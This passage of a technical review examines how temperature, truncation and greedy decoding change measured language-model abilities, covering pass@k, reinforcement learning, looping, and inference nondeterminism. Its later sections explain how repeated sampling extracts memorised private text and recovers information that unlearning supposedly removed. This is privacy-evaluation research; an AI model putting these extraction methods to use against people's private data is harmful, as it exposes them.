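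"More varied" needs some care as an explanation. On a single question the samples are independent draws, and pass@k rises whenever the success rate rises, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a hundred. The best temperature depends on k only because a benchmark averages over many questions. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard question, with these invented success rates:

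| Setting | Easy question | Hard question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| High temperature | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

With one attempt, the model scores higher at the low temperature because it does better on the easy question. With a hundred attempts, it solves the easy question at either temperature, so any difference in score comes from the hard question.

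### Different questions at different temperatures

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) make the stronger claim that a model can solve some hard questions only at certain temperatures. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about what characters in stories believe. They drew 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer.

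On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 18 problems at least once at T = 0.6, and 22 when Wu and colleagues counted a success at any temperature. Across all models and tests, pooling the temperatures added 7.3 percentage points on average. Because easy questions dominate the average success rate on single attempts, that rate was almost the same at every temperature, much as Renze and Guven had found.

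One of the hard problems is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, the model solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts by reducing it to the equation sin(5x) = k/7 and counting the solutions for each whole number k from −7 to 7. At T = 0.9, no attempt used this method. AIME answers are whole numbers that a model can guess, so when 32 or fewer of the 1,024 answers to a problem were correct, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check the reasoning and discarded answers with faulty arguments.

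Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. Both models wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. With 128 samples per question at a single temperature, the original model solved slightly fewer problems than Polaris. When its answers from temperatures up to 1.4 were pooled, it solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, as many as Polaris, though not the same 27. But if each temperature had its own 128 samples, the original model had about 1,800 attempts per question against 128 for Polaris. It also did worse than Polaris on a single attempt, so varying the temperature didn't replace the further training for a user who wants one good answer.

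### Unsolved, or not solved yet

Without truncation, sampling at any temperature above zero leaves every finite answer possible. "Solvable only at T = 0.7" can therefore only mean that the model found the answer at T = 0.7 within a certain number of samples and didn't find it at other temperatures. How much a failure tells us depends on that number. For a success rate p, an even chance of at least one success takes ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) samples:

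| Success rate | Samples for an even chance of one success | Chance of a success in 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 10% |

With 1,024 samples, a question with a success rate of 0.1% will look unsolvable about a third of the time. So the two successes on the sine problem are weak evidence that T = 0.7 works better for it than T = 0.9. If the success rate were the same at both temperatures, two successes would fall at the same temperature half the time.

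The pooled results also use twelve times as many samples as the results at T = 0.6. If a model had a 0.05% chance of solving a question on each attempt at every temperature, it would have a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts and a 99.8% chance in the pooled 12,289. Pooling would therefore make the model look more capable even if temperature had no effect.

Wu and colleagues ran one comparison with similar numbers of samples. They gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts per AIME 2025 question at T = 0.7. Some new right answers appeared after the first 1,024 attempts, but GPT-5 classified their reasoning as invalid, so the number of solved problems didn't rise. Pooling samples across temperatures solved two more problems, raising the score by 6.67 points. This is their best evidence that temperature matters beyond the number of attempts, but it covers one model and 30 problems.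 Luck could explain the difference if the model solved each of the two extra problems only once in the pooled run, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 12,000 at every temperature would remain unsolved in 13,312 attempts a third of the time.

### How the best temperature varies

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on each question changes with temperature. They tested four models on mathematics, programming and the same kind of stories about beliefs, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the question, the success rate started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the rate started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. Such a curve has no sharp boundary between the temperatures at which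 the model can solve the question and those at which it can't.

They define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

where P is the success rate at the best temperature. H is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success, so a success rate of 0.1% means a hardness of about 1,000. The range of temperatures at which the success rate is at least half of its peak gets narrower as questions get harder, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardness. Even hard questions therefore share many of their good temperatures.

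This overlap limits what a mixture of temperatures can add. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and each has success rate P_E at its own best temperature and P_C at a compromise temperature between the two. With K attempts per question, a mixture makes only half of them at the question's best temperature. If the other half all fail, the expected number of successes per question is K × P_E / 2 for the mixture and K × P_C for the compromise. When success rates are small, the mixture therefore does better only if P_E is more than twice P_C.

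In the experiments, the best possible mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Most of that advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose a single temperature for each K. An even spread over the temperatures, which Wu and colleagues had used, did somewhat worse than a well-chosen single temperature, but never much worse, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune the temperature.

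They also explain why the number of attempts matters so much. With K attempts, the model will almost always solve questions whose hardness is far below K and almost never solve those whose hardness is far above it, whatever the temperature. Temperature mostly affects questions whose hardness is close to K, which for a hundred attempts means success rates between roughly 0.16% and 3%. If higher temperatures tend to work best for harder questions, this accounts for Codex's two best temperatures.

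*CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) offers some evidence that temperature changes which problems a model can solve. The method samples half of the attempts at T = 0.8, has a second model score the answers, then fits a new temperature to the highest-scoring ones and uses it for the other half. It also fits a shift that raises some logits and lowers others. On 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, the fitted temperature rose with difficulty and with the number of attempts. Tang, Chen and Cavallaro suggest that extra attempts at low temperature add little because they tend to repeat the same answer.

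But a fitted temperature doesn't necessarily give the highest success rate, because the method picks the temperature that makes the highest-scoring answers most probable, and some of those answers may be wrong. When Tang and colleagues used the fitted temperature without the shift, it didn't help. With 256 attempts, a small Llama model scored 50.6%, against 50.8% at a constant T = 0.8, and a Qwen model scored 76.6%, against 76.8%. Adding the shift raised these scores to 51.8% and 77.8%. The experiment is better evidence that difficulty is linked to variety in good answers than that choosing a temperature for each problem helps.

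### Making an answer unlikely and making it impossible

Temperature by itself only changes how likely each answer is, whereas greedy decoding and truncation exclude some answers. For example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 makes the A/B model's right answer less likely, but only greedy decoding makes it impossible.

Changing the temperature can also exclude answers if the procedure uses top-p, as in the A/B model. Suppose that only two tokens have any appreciable probability at some point, that top-p is 0.95, and that the software applies the temperature first. The procedure discards the second token if the first token's probability is at least 0.95 after temperature scaling. The table gives the probability the first token needs at T = 1 for this to happen.

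| Temperature | First token's probability at T = 1 that excludes the second |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 |

Chen and colleagues used the same top-p. If their software worked in this order, then at T = 0.2 Codex could never choose a token with a probability of 0.3 when the only alternative had 0.7, but at T = 0.8 it could. Some of the programs it found only at the higher temperature may have been impossible to generate at the lower one, rather than just rare.

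In practice, a very low probability can be as bad as zero. If a solution depends on a token with odds of 1 to 999 at T = 1, the odds at T = 0.2 are about 1 to 10^15, and nobody will draw enough samples to see it. Conversely, the mere possibility of an answer means little, since even UNIFORM gives every answer some probability. It is more useful to ask how many samples a success takes and whether anyone could draw that many.

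### Models before and after reinforcement learning

The interpretation of an experiment by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) depends on the same question. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 samples per question. The trained models did better with few samples, but as the number of samples grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 samples per question.

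In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested at several stages. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Model | Training problems | New problems from the same collection | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

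Training more than doubled pass@1 in every column. Pass@256 mostly fell slightly, although after 150 steps the trained model was a point ahead of the original on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model had solved at least once. On AIME 2024, an original model solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the original missed. They concluded that the trained models' abilities remain bounded by those of the originals. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise a model's results at every k.

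Yue and colleagues sampled at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which could affect the claim that training made some problems unsolvable. Suppose training raises the probability of a model's most likely token from 0.8 to 0.9. These settings would keep the original model's second most likely token but discard the trained model's. The trained model may still give the missing solutions some probability that truncation removes before sampling.

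Reinforcement learning makes a model's choices less varied, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its choices were as varied as the original's at T = 0.6. On one test this took a temperature of 0.9, at which top-p also removes fewer tokens. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than lower the temperature, although this comparison doesn't rule out some effect of truncation.

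The main objection to their conclusion is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of 64%. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They argue that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning, and that their measure resolves the conflict between earlier results. Wu and colleagues agree that the trained models stay ahead once such a check removes the guesses.

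Yue and colleagues anticipated that some correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning on the hardest questions. Among the AIME 2024 problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. These numbers are small, but the researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing may therefore explain much of the original models' success on questions with short numerical answers, but probably not the results on code.

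### One success in a thousand samples

If a model solves a problem through sound reasoning but with a probability of only 0.001 at its best temperature, it doesn't have the ability to solve it on Harding and Sharadin's account, because their definition requires reliable success under some set of conditions. A change in temperature that raises the number of successes in a thousand samples from zero to one therefore doesn't give the model the ability. Reinforcement learning that raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.4 or 0.9 might, even if the original model could already produce every solution. Harding and Sharadin would describe the result as a new model with an ability that the old one lacked, whereas Yue and colleagues describe the same change as more efficient sampling of an existing ability.

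If the capability belongs to a whole system, whether the system can solve a problem depends on what surrounds the network. With a perfect checker, the network solves the problem 63% of the time when given 1,000 attempts and 95% when given 3,000. A programmer with a good set of tests can build such a system. For the AIME problems, the researchers checked attempts against the answer key, which isn't available to someone who needs the answer.

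On the distribution view, researchers should report the success rate of 0.001 and the temperature used. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* would treat the problem as neither impossible for the model nor within its capability if the rate lies between the paper's two thresholds. Wu and colleagues divide questions into solvable and unsolvable, which loses this information. Two questions with the same success rate of 0.001 can be classified differently because the model happens to solve one and not the other in 1,024 samples.

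## What greedy decoding fails to show: reasoning paths and memorised text

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, and that answer is not always the best the model can do. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable answer. In the A/B example, greedy decoding produces a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1, although the right answer has a probability of 0.4. Research on machine translation has shown that the most probable answer can also be useless.

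### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences under a system that translated English news into German. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by less than 1, so their search could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This meant they did not have to check every possible translation, which would have been impossible. The table compares this exact search with two ordinary methods. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

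| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with a beam of ten | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding and beam search gave reasonable translations only because they failed to find the empty one.

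This happens because probability is divided among many possible long answers. If a good translation has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its total probability is 0.8^30, or about 0.0012. An empty translation consists of a single end-of-text token, so it is more probable than the good one if that token has a probability of 0.002 at the start. Thousands of good translations may together hold nearly all the probability, but exact search compares them individually. Sampling at T = 1 would return the empty translation only once in 500 draws on average.

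The results fit this explanation. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded very short translations, the search returned ones that were still much too short. But when they required each translation to be as long as the human one, exact search did slightly better than beam search, with a BLEU of 37.9 against 37.0 on about half of the sentences. High probability was therefore a reasonable guide to quality only among translations of the right length.

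### Repetition

Greedy decoding also tends to make longer texts repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three repetitions of the same phrase. This happened in 73.66% of passages with greedy decoding, 28.94% with beam search of width 16 and 0.36% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, compared with 0.28% of human text. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs, so the model becomes less likely to leave a loop the longer it lasts.

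A better search for probable text would not have helped, because human text is much less probable than the greedy passages. The typical token had a probability of about 0.67 in the greedy passages and 0.08 in human text. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a trick. A normal sequence contains about 40 tails, even though tails is the less likely result of each toss.

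Holtzman and colleagues suspected that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attributed repetition to training, which leaves repeated text with too much probability. When they penalised repetition during training, the models repeated themselves less, even with greedy decoding and beam search. At least part of the problem was therefore in the network's probabilities, and greedy decoding made it easier to see.

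### Reasoning models that loop

Repetition has become a problem again with reasoning models, which is why their developers advise against greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a version with 32 billion in 37%. Harder problems usually caused more loops; OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

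Greedy decoding can't be the only cause of looping, because some models rarely loop under it. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its greedy responses and the teacher in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, the two would have looped equally often. In one case, Pipis and colleagues had the teacher greedily continue the student's text from just before a loop, and it made progress.

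Researchers trained small networks on an artificial maze to find out how imperfect learning could cause loops. Five paths lead away from a junction, and one ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the junction takes the right path with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. A network that hasn't learned which path is right will divide the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Going back then becomes the most probable step, so greedy decoding keeps returning to the start. The trained network reached the goal in only 5.5% of its greedy attempts, although picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. Higher temperatures mostly ended the loops but raised accuracy only to about the level of guessing, because the network had not learned which path was right.

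Accuracy rose much further when the training examples also included wrong turns followed by a return to the start. The network then reached the goal in about 72% of attempts at T = 1 and almost never under greedy decoding. It still hadn't learned the right path, and succeeded by trying paths until it reached the goal, which took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Its success depended partly on the random draws, but UNIFORM could not have succeeded this way, because it would have followed connections that aren't in the maze.

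In another version, the walker in the training examples chose among the five paths at random and started again after each failure. The network learned nearly equal probabilities for the paths but kept giving the same ones slightly higher probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it often chose the same wrong path repeatedly and succeeded in 44% of attempts. With sampling, it succeeded in about 99%. Pipis and colleagues then changed the training examples so that the walker favoured paths it had not yet tried. A network trained on these succeeded every time under greedy decoding. It kept track of the paths it had visited, whereas the earlier network depended on the sampler to avoid repeating itself.

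The earlier network therefore had most of the skill, but the sampler supplied a part that the network could have learned with better training. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" where the errors in learning are large. Their mazes show how loops can arise, but identifying the mechanism in a real reasoning model is much harder, and several may act together.

### Reasoning that starts with an unlikely token

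Greedy decoding can also produce a short, fluent answer that skips the necessary working. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models questions without asking them to reason. They began a separate answer with each of the ten most probable first tokens, then completed each one greedily.

One question asked how much a man called Kylar would pay for 16 glasses if each cost $5 but every second glass cost only 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large immediately answered $60. When its answer began with the tenth-ranked token instead of the top-ranked one, the model wrote out the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64.

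Someone who doesn't know the answer still has to choose among the ten attempts. Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the most probable token and the runner-up at each token of the final answer, and chose the attempt with the largest average gap. For Kylar's question, the gap was 0.994 for the correct answer and 0.029 for the greedy one. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the arithmetic test, 88% of the attempts chosen this way contained written reasoning. The table gives the accuracy on the full test.

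| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote among ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, choice by size of lead | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Greedy decoding with a prompt that asks for reasoning | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Ordinary sampling could not replace the method. Single samples from Mistral-7B at T = 0.7 were right only 7.5% of the time, because the model nearly always started with a direct answer. Changing the temperature has a limited effect on this, because at any temperature PaLM-2 would begin its answer to the Kylar question with the tenth-ranked token in at most a tenth of attempts.

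Choosing the most probable of the ten attempts didn't work either. PaLM-2 answered 37% of the first 100 questions correctly this way, compared with 44% using greedy decoding and 72% using Wang and Zhou's method. Written reasoning is longer than a direct answer, so it tends to have a lower total probability, as good translations did in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment. Correcting for length raised the accuracy only to 51%.

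Wang and Zhou conclude that models can reason after pretraining alone and that greedy decoding obscures this. Joshi and colleagues later made a similar claim, but Wang and Zhou's experiment is better evidence for it. Their procedure does no arithmetic and would get nothing useful from UNIFORM. A prompt that asks for reasoning also brings out the ability under greedy decoding, and for PaLM-2 it works better than trying ten beginnings. So the network can do many of these calculations once something makes it start. The procedure makes it start and chooses among the ten attempts, so the network and the procedure together produce the 63.2%.

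The gains were smaller when the model was less capable of the task. When PaLM-2 had to track which side of a coin was up through two possible flips, the method raised its accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, close to what guessing would give. Wang and Zhou found that the model often wrote out the first steps correctly and then lost track of the coin.

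### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du's sampler is designed to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the A/B example with α = 2, the right answer gets 0.4², or 0.16, before rescaling. The six wrong answers get 0.1² each, or 0.06 in total. The success rate is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06), or about 0.73.

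A temperature of 0.5 lowers the rate to 0.31 instead, because it squares the 0.6 of the first token A, which is the sum of the six wrong answers. The power distribution squares each of them before adding them up, and many small numbers lose far more by being squared separately. A higher power widens the gap:

| Power α | Success rate with the power distribution | Success rate at temperature 1/α |
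|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The power distribution favours beginnings that lead to a few very probable answers over beginnings that lead to many improbable ones. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, it differs from the model's own distribution mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain.

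Karan and Du used α = 4. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they reported these results on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of power sampling's improvement on mathematics and programming. On MATH500, low temperature added 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8 but generated about nine times as many tokens. Low temperature evidently works better on real problems than in the A/B example. Power sampling also beat reinforcement learning in some comparisons, but some of those results mean little. Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2% on programming with power sampling and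 13.4% after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning had lowered its score from 21.3%.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a sampler for the same distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster and equalled or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports less favourable results for the original sampler, using Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, greedy decoding 13.33% and ordinary sampling (T = 0.6) 9.58%. On 90 earlier problems, both kinds of sampling scored 10.00% and greedy decoding 11.11%. These differences are small for so few problems, but they don't suggest a large hidden ability.

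In that test, power sampling also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is a risk for any method that looks for probable text. As α grows without limit, the power distribution puts all its probability on the most probable answer, which for Stahlberg and Byrne's system was usually an empty one. Karan and Du acknowledge that the most probable answer isn't necessarily the best, so they chose a moderate power.

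Karan and Du's results on repeated attempts support their claim that the solutions come from the network. On MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than ordinary sampling when both had few attempts, but about the same number when both had many. The original model could therefore already produce right answers to about as many problems, and the sampler made those answers more frequent. The results don't show that the network could already solve the problems reliably on one attempt.

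### Memorised passages

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, including private information. To measure this, researchers usually give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether greedy decoding continues it word for word. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this test can miss memorised text.

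In one experiment, Pythia 12B received the first 50 tokens of a passage, and greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 of the next 50. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the passage. If it had chosen the correct token, all the remaining ones would have ranked first. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and T = 1, the model had a 16.2% probability of reproducing all 50 tokens.

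Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts it takes to extract a passage. This is the pass@k formula solved for the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_z, a chance of at least p that one of n attempts succeeds requires

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

With p_z = 0.162, four attempts give a better than even chance of extracting the passage, and 14 give at least a 90% chance. One run of the network over the known passage gives p_z, so researchers can measure the risk without making these attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

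Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling would extract 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The decoding method also changed which model looked riskier. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling, regardless of the number of attempts.

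The figure for unlimited attempts depends on truncation. Top-k sampling can never produce a passage that contains a token ranked below 40th, which keeps the figure at 9.04%. Without truncation, every passage is possible, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce all of them, including text the model had never seen. Producing a passage after many attempts is therefore not evidence that the model memorised it, unless the result is compared with results for unseen text.

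Hayes and colleagues compared Enron passages with 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. They counted the passages that had at least a 10% chance of being extracted within a given number of attempts. Practically none of the unseen emails qualified until the number of attempts exceeded 50,000. Even with very many attempts, fewer than 1% did, compared with more than 5% of the Enron passages. The unseen emails came from a collection used to study spam, so they may have been harder to predict for other reasons, but the gap is large.

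Greedy decoding can also make extraction look easier than it is for ordinary users. If each token in a 50-token passage ranks first with a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, while sampling at T = 1 does so only 8% of the time. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts before it had an even chance of extracting as many passages as greedy decoding.

Memorised text is the clearest case of masking in this section. No sampler of this kind could supply 50 specific tokens, and UNIFORM would produce them about once in 10^235 attempts, so the passage comes from the network. Greedy decoding hides it by picking one wrong token. A model that got arithmetic right 16.2% of the time would hardly count as able to do it, but that rate can be enough for extracting memorised text. As Hayes and colleagues point out, someone looking for a phone or credit card number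 can often check each result by other means, and needs to find the right one only once.

### Models that seem to have forgotten

Developers sometimes want a trained model to forget something, such as private or dangerous information. Unlearning methods change the model's parameters to achieve this without retraining from scratch. Most tests of these methods have used greedy decoding, and a model passes if it no longer gives the unwanted answer.

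Scholten and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated such tests with plain sampling. They report that sampling defeated all the leading unlearning methods, "retrieving most if not all" of the supposedly unlearned information. They argue that evaluators should therefore measure the distribution of a model's answers, with statistical guarantees on how much information the model leaks.

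Suppose that, after unlearning, a model asked for someone's age refuses to answer with probability 0.95 and gives the correct age with probability 0.05. Greedy decoding never reveals the age, but sampling reveals it in one of every 20 attempts on average. Over 100 attempts, the probability of seeing it at least once is 99.4%.

*Leak@k* (2025) criticises Scholten and colleagues for averaging leakage over single answers, which would give 5% in this example, even though a determined user can ask many times. It also notes that once sampling selects the first token of a sensitive answer, such as the "1" in "13 years", the model gives the following tokens much more probability. In Hayes and colleagues' memorised passage, one unlikely token likewise came before a series of likely ones.

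By 2026, sampling was one of several standard ways to check whether a model has really forgotten. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses it alongside repeating key words in the prompt and storing the parameters at lower precision. Lower precision can undo unlearning that changed the parameters only slightly, but it also alters the network, so Harding and Sharadin would say that the recovered answer came from a different model. Sampling doesn't change the parameters, so it is more direct evidence about the network that the developer released.

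Even so, a correct answer among many samples doesn't prove that the model retained the information. A model that never saw the person's age might guess it with a probability of 0.05, and would then produce it as often in a hundred attempts as the model in the example. To tell memory from guessing, evaluators need to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the information. If the unlearned model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and the other model gives it 0.1% of the time, some of the information remains in the network. If both give it 5% of the time, the correct answers are lucky guesses. The comparison matters most for ages, dates and yes/no questions, and much less for long passages that nobody could guess.

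As remedies, Scholten and colleagues suggest training the model to give less varied answers and adjusting the temperature during decoding. *Leak@k* objects that this training makes all the model's answers more uniform, when it should remove only the sensitive tokens and keep the answers varied. If the temperature adjustment is part of the decoding software, it can protect people who use the model through a company's service, but anyone who has the parameters can sample at a different temperature and recover whatever the network still holds.

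## Should evaluators fix the settings?

The simplest rule for evaluators is to choose one temperature and one top-p before the test and use them for every model. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on tasks such as counting the letters in a word, recognising palindromes and finding the longest of several strings. It used T = 0 and a top-p of 1.0 for every model, citing reproducibility. Renze and Guven had recommended T = 0 for the same reason.

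Using a single setting also requires far fewer answers. SyntaxBench contains 3,200 test items. Larni and colleagues vary the number of worked examples in the prompt and, if a model can answer with or without written reasoning, test it both ways. Such a model answers each item six times, for a total of 19,200 answers. Taking ten samples at each of five temperatures would raise that total to 960,000.

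Finally, fixing the setting in advance prevents evaluators from picking a favourable one after seeing the scores. Suppose that a model performs equally well at ten temperatures, and that random sampling gives the score of a single run a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. An evaluator who tries all ten temperatures and publishes the best score will overstate the model's success rate by about 2 points on average, giving the model an advantage over a competitor tested only once.

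### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Larni and colleagues claim only that outputs are reproducible with a given version of the software that runs the model. Even that may be too strong, because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

Computers store the numbers inside a network with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1,230 + 8 to 1,240. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

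A graphics chip (GPU) running a language model divides work among many cores, but the calculations that produce the model's logits don't normally depend on which core finishes first. Engineers at Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. They reject the common explanation that GPUs cause variation by adding up the cores' results in the order in which they finish, which could vary at random.

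The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can work out whole sums by itself. If it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. The number of requests can therefore affect the rounding, although the text of other users' requests doesn't affect the answer.

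Suppose someone sends the same question at temperature 0 at night and again at noon. The server is busier at noon, so it uses a larger batch, adds the numbers in a different order and computes slightly different logits. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, even a difference in the last digit can decide a near-tie between the top two tokens, and the rest of the answer may then change.

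Storing numbers with more digits makes such changes rarer. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only multiples of 1/16 for numbers near 12, while the 32-bit format FP32 has steps of about a millionth. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 setups that differ in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs. With BF16, both accuracy and answer length varied between setups. With FP32, the variation almost disappeared, but each number takes up twice as much memory. Thinking Machines proposes software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it runs somewhat slower.

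It is less clear how often this changes an answer. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four different batches. The answer differed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight identical prompts, but matched the original in the three larger batches. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports that a rerun with a different GPU driver exactly reproduced all 80 records of a model's work with software tools, although greedy decoding did not give identical results for every task within a run.

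Larni and colleagues sent their requests concurrently, so their batch sizes may have varied. Most answers without reasoning were probably too short for this to matter much. With reasoning, an answer could run to 8,192 tokens and could change at every near-tie between possible next tokens.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the token probabilities and may therefore also affect results above temperature 0. But the effect on a success rate can be much smaller than at temperature 0. Suppose two tokens are tied, and one leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. Rounding then puts the right token's logit 1/16 ahead in one run and 1/16 behind in another. At T = 1, the success rate is 52% in the first run and 48% in the second. Under greedy decoding, it is 100% and 0%. On a question like this, the success rate is less reproducible under greedy decoding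 than under sampling, even though sampling produces more varied text.

### Variation between runs

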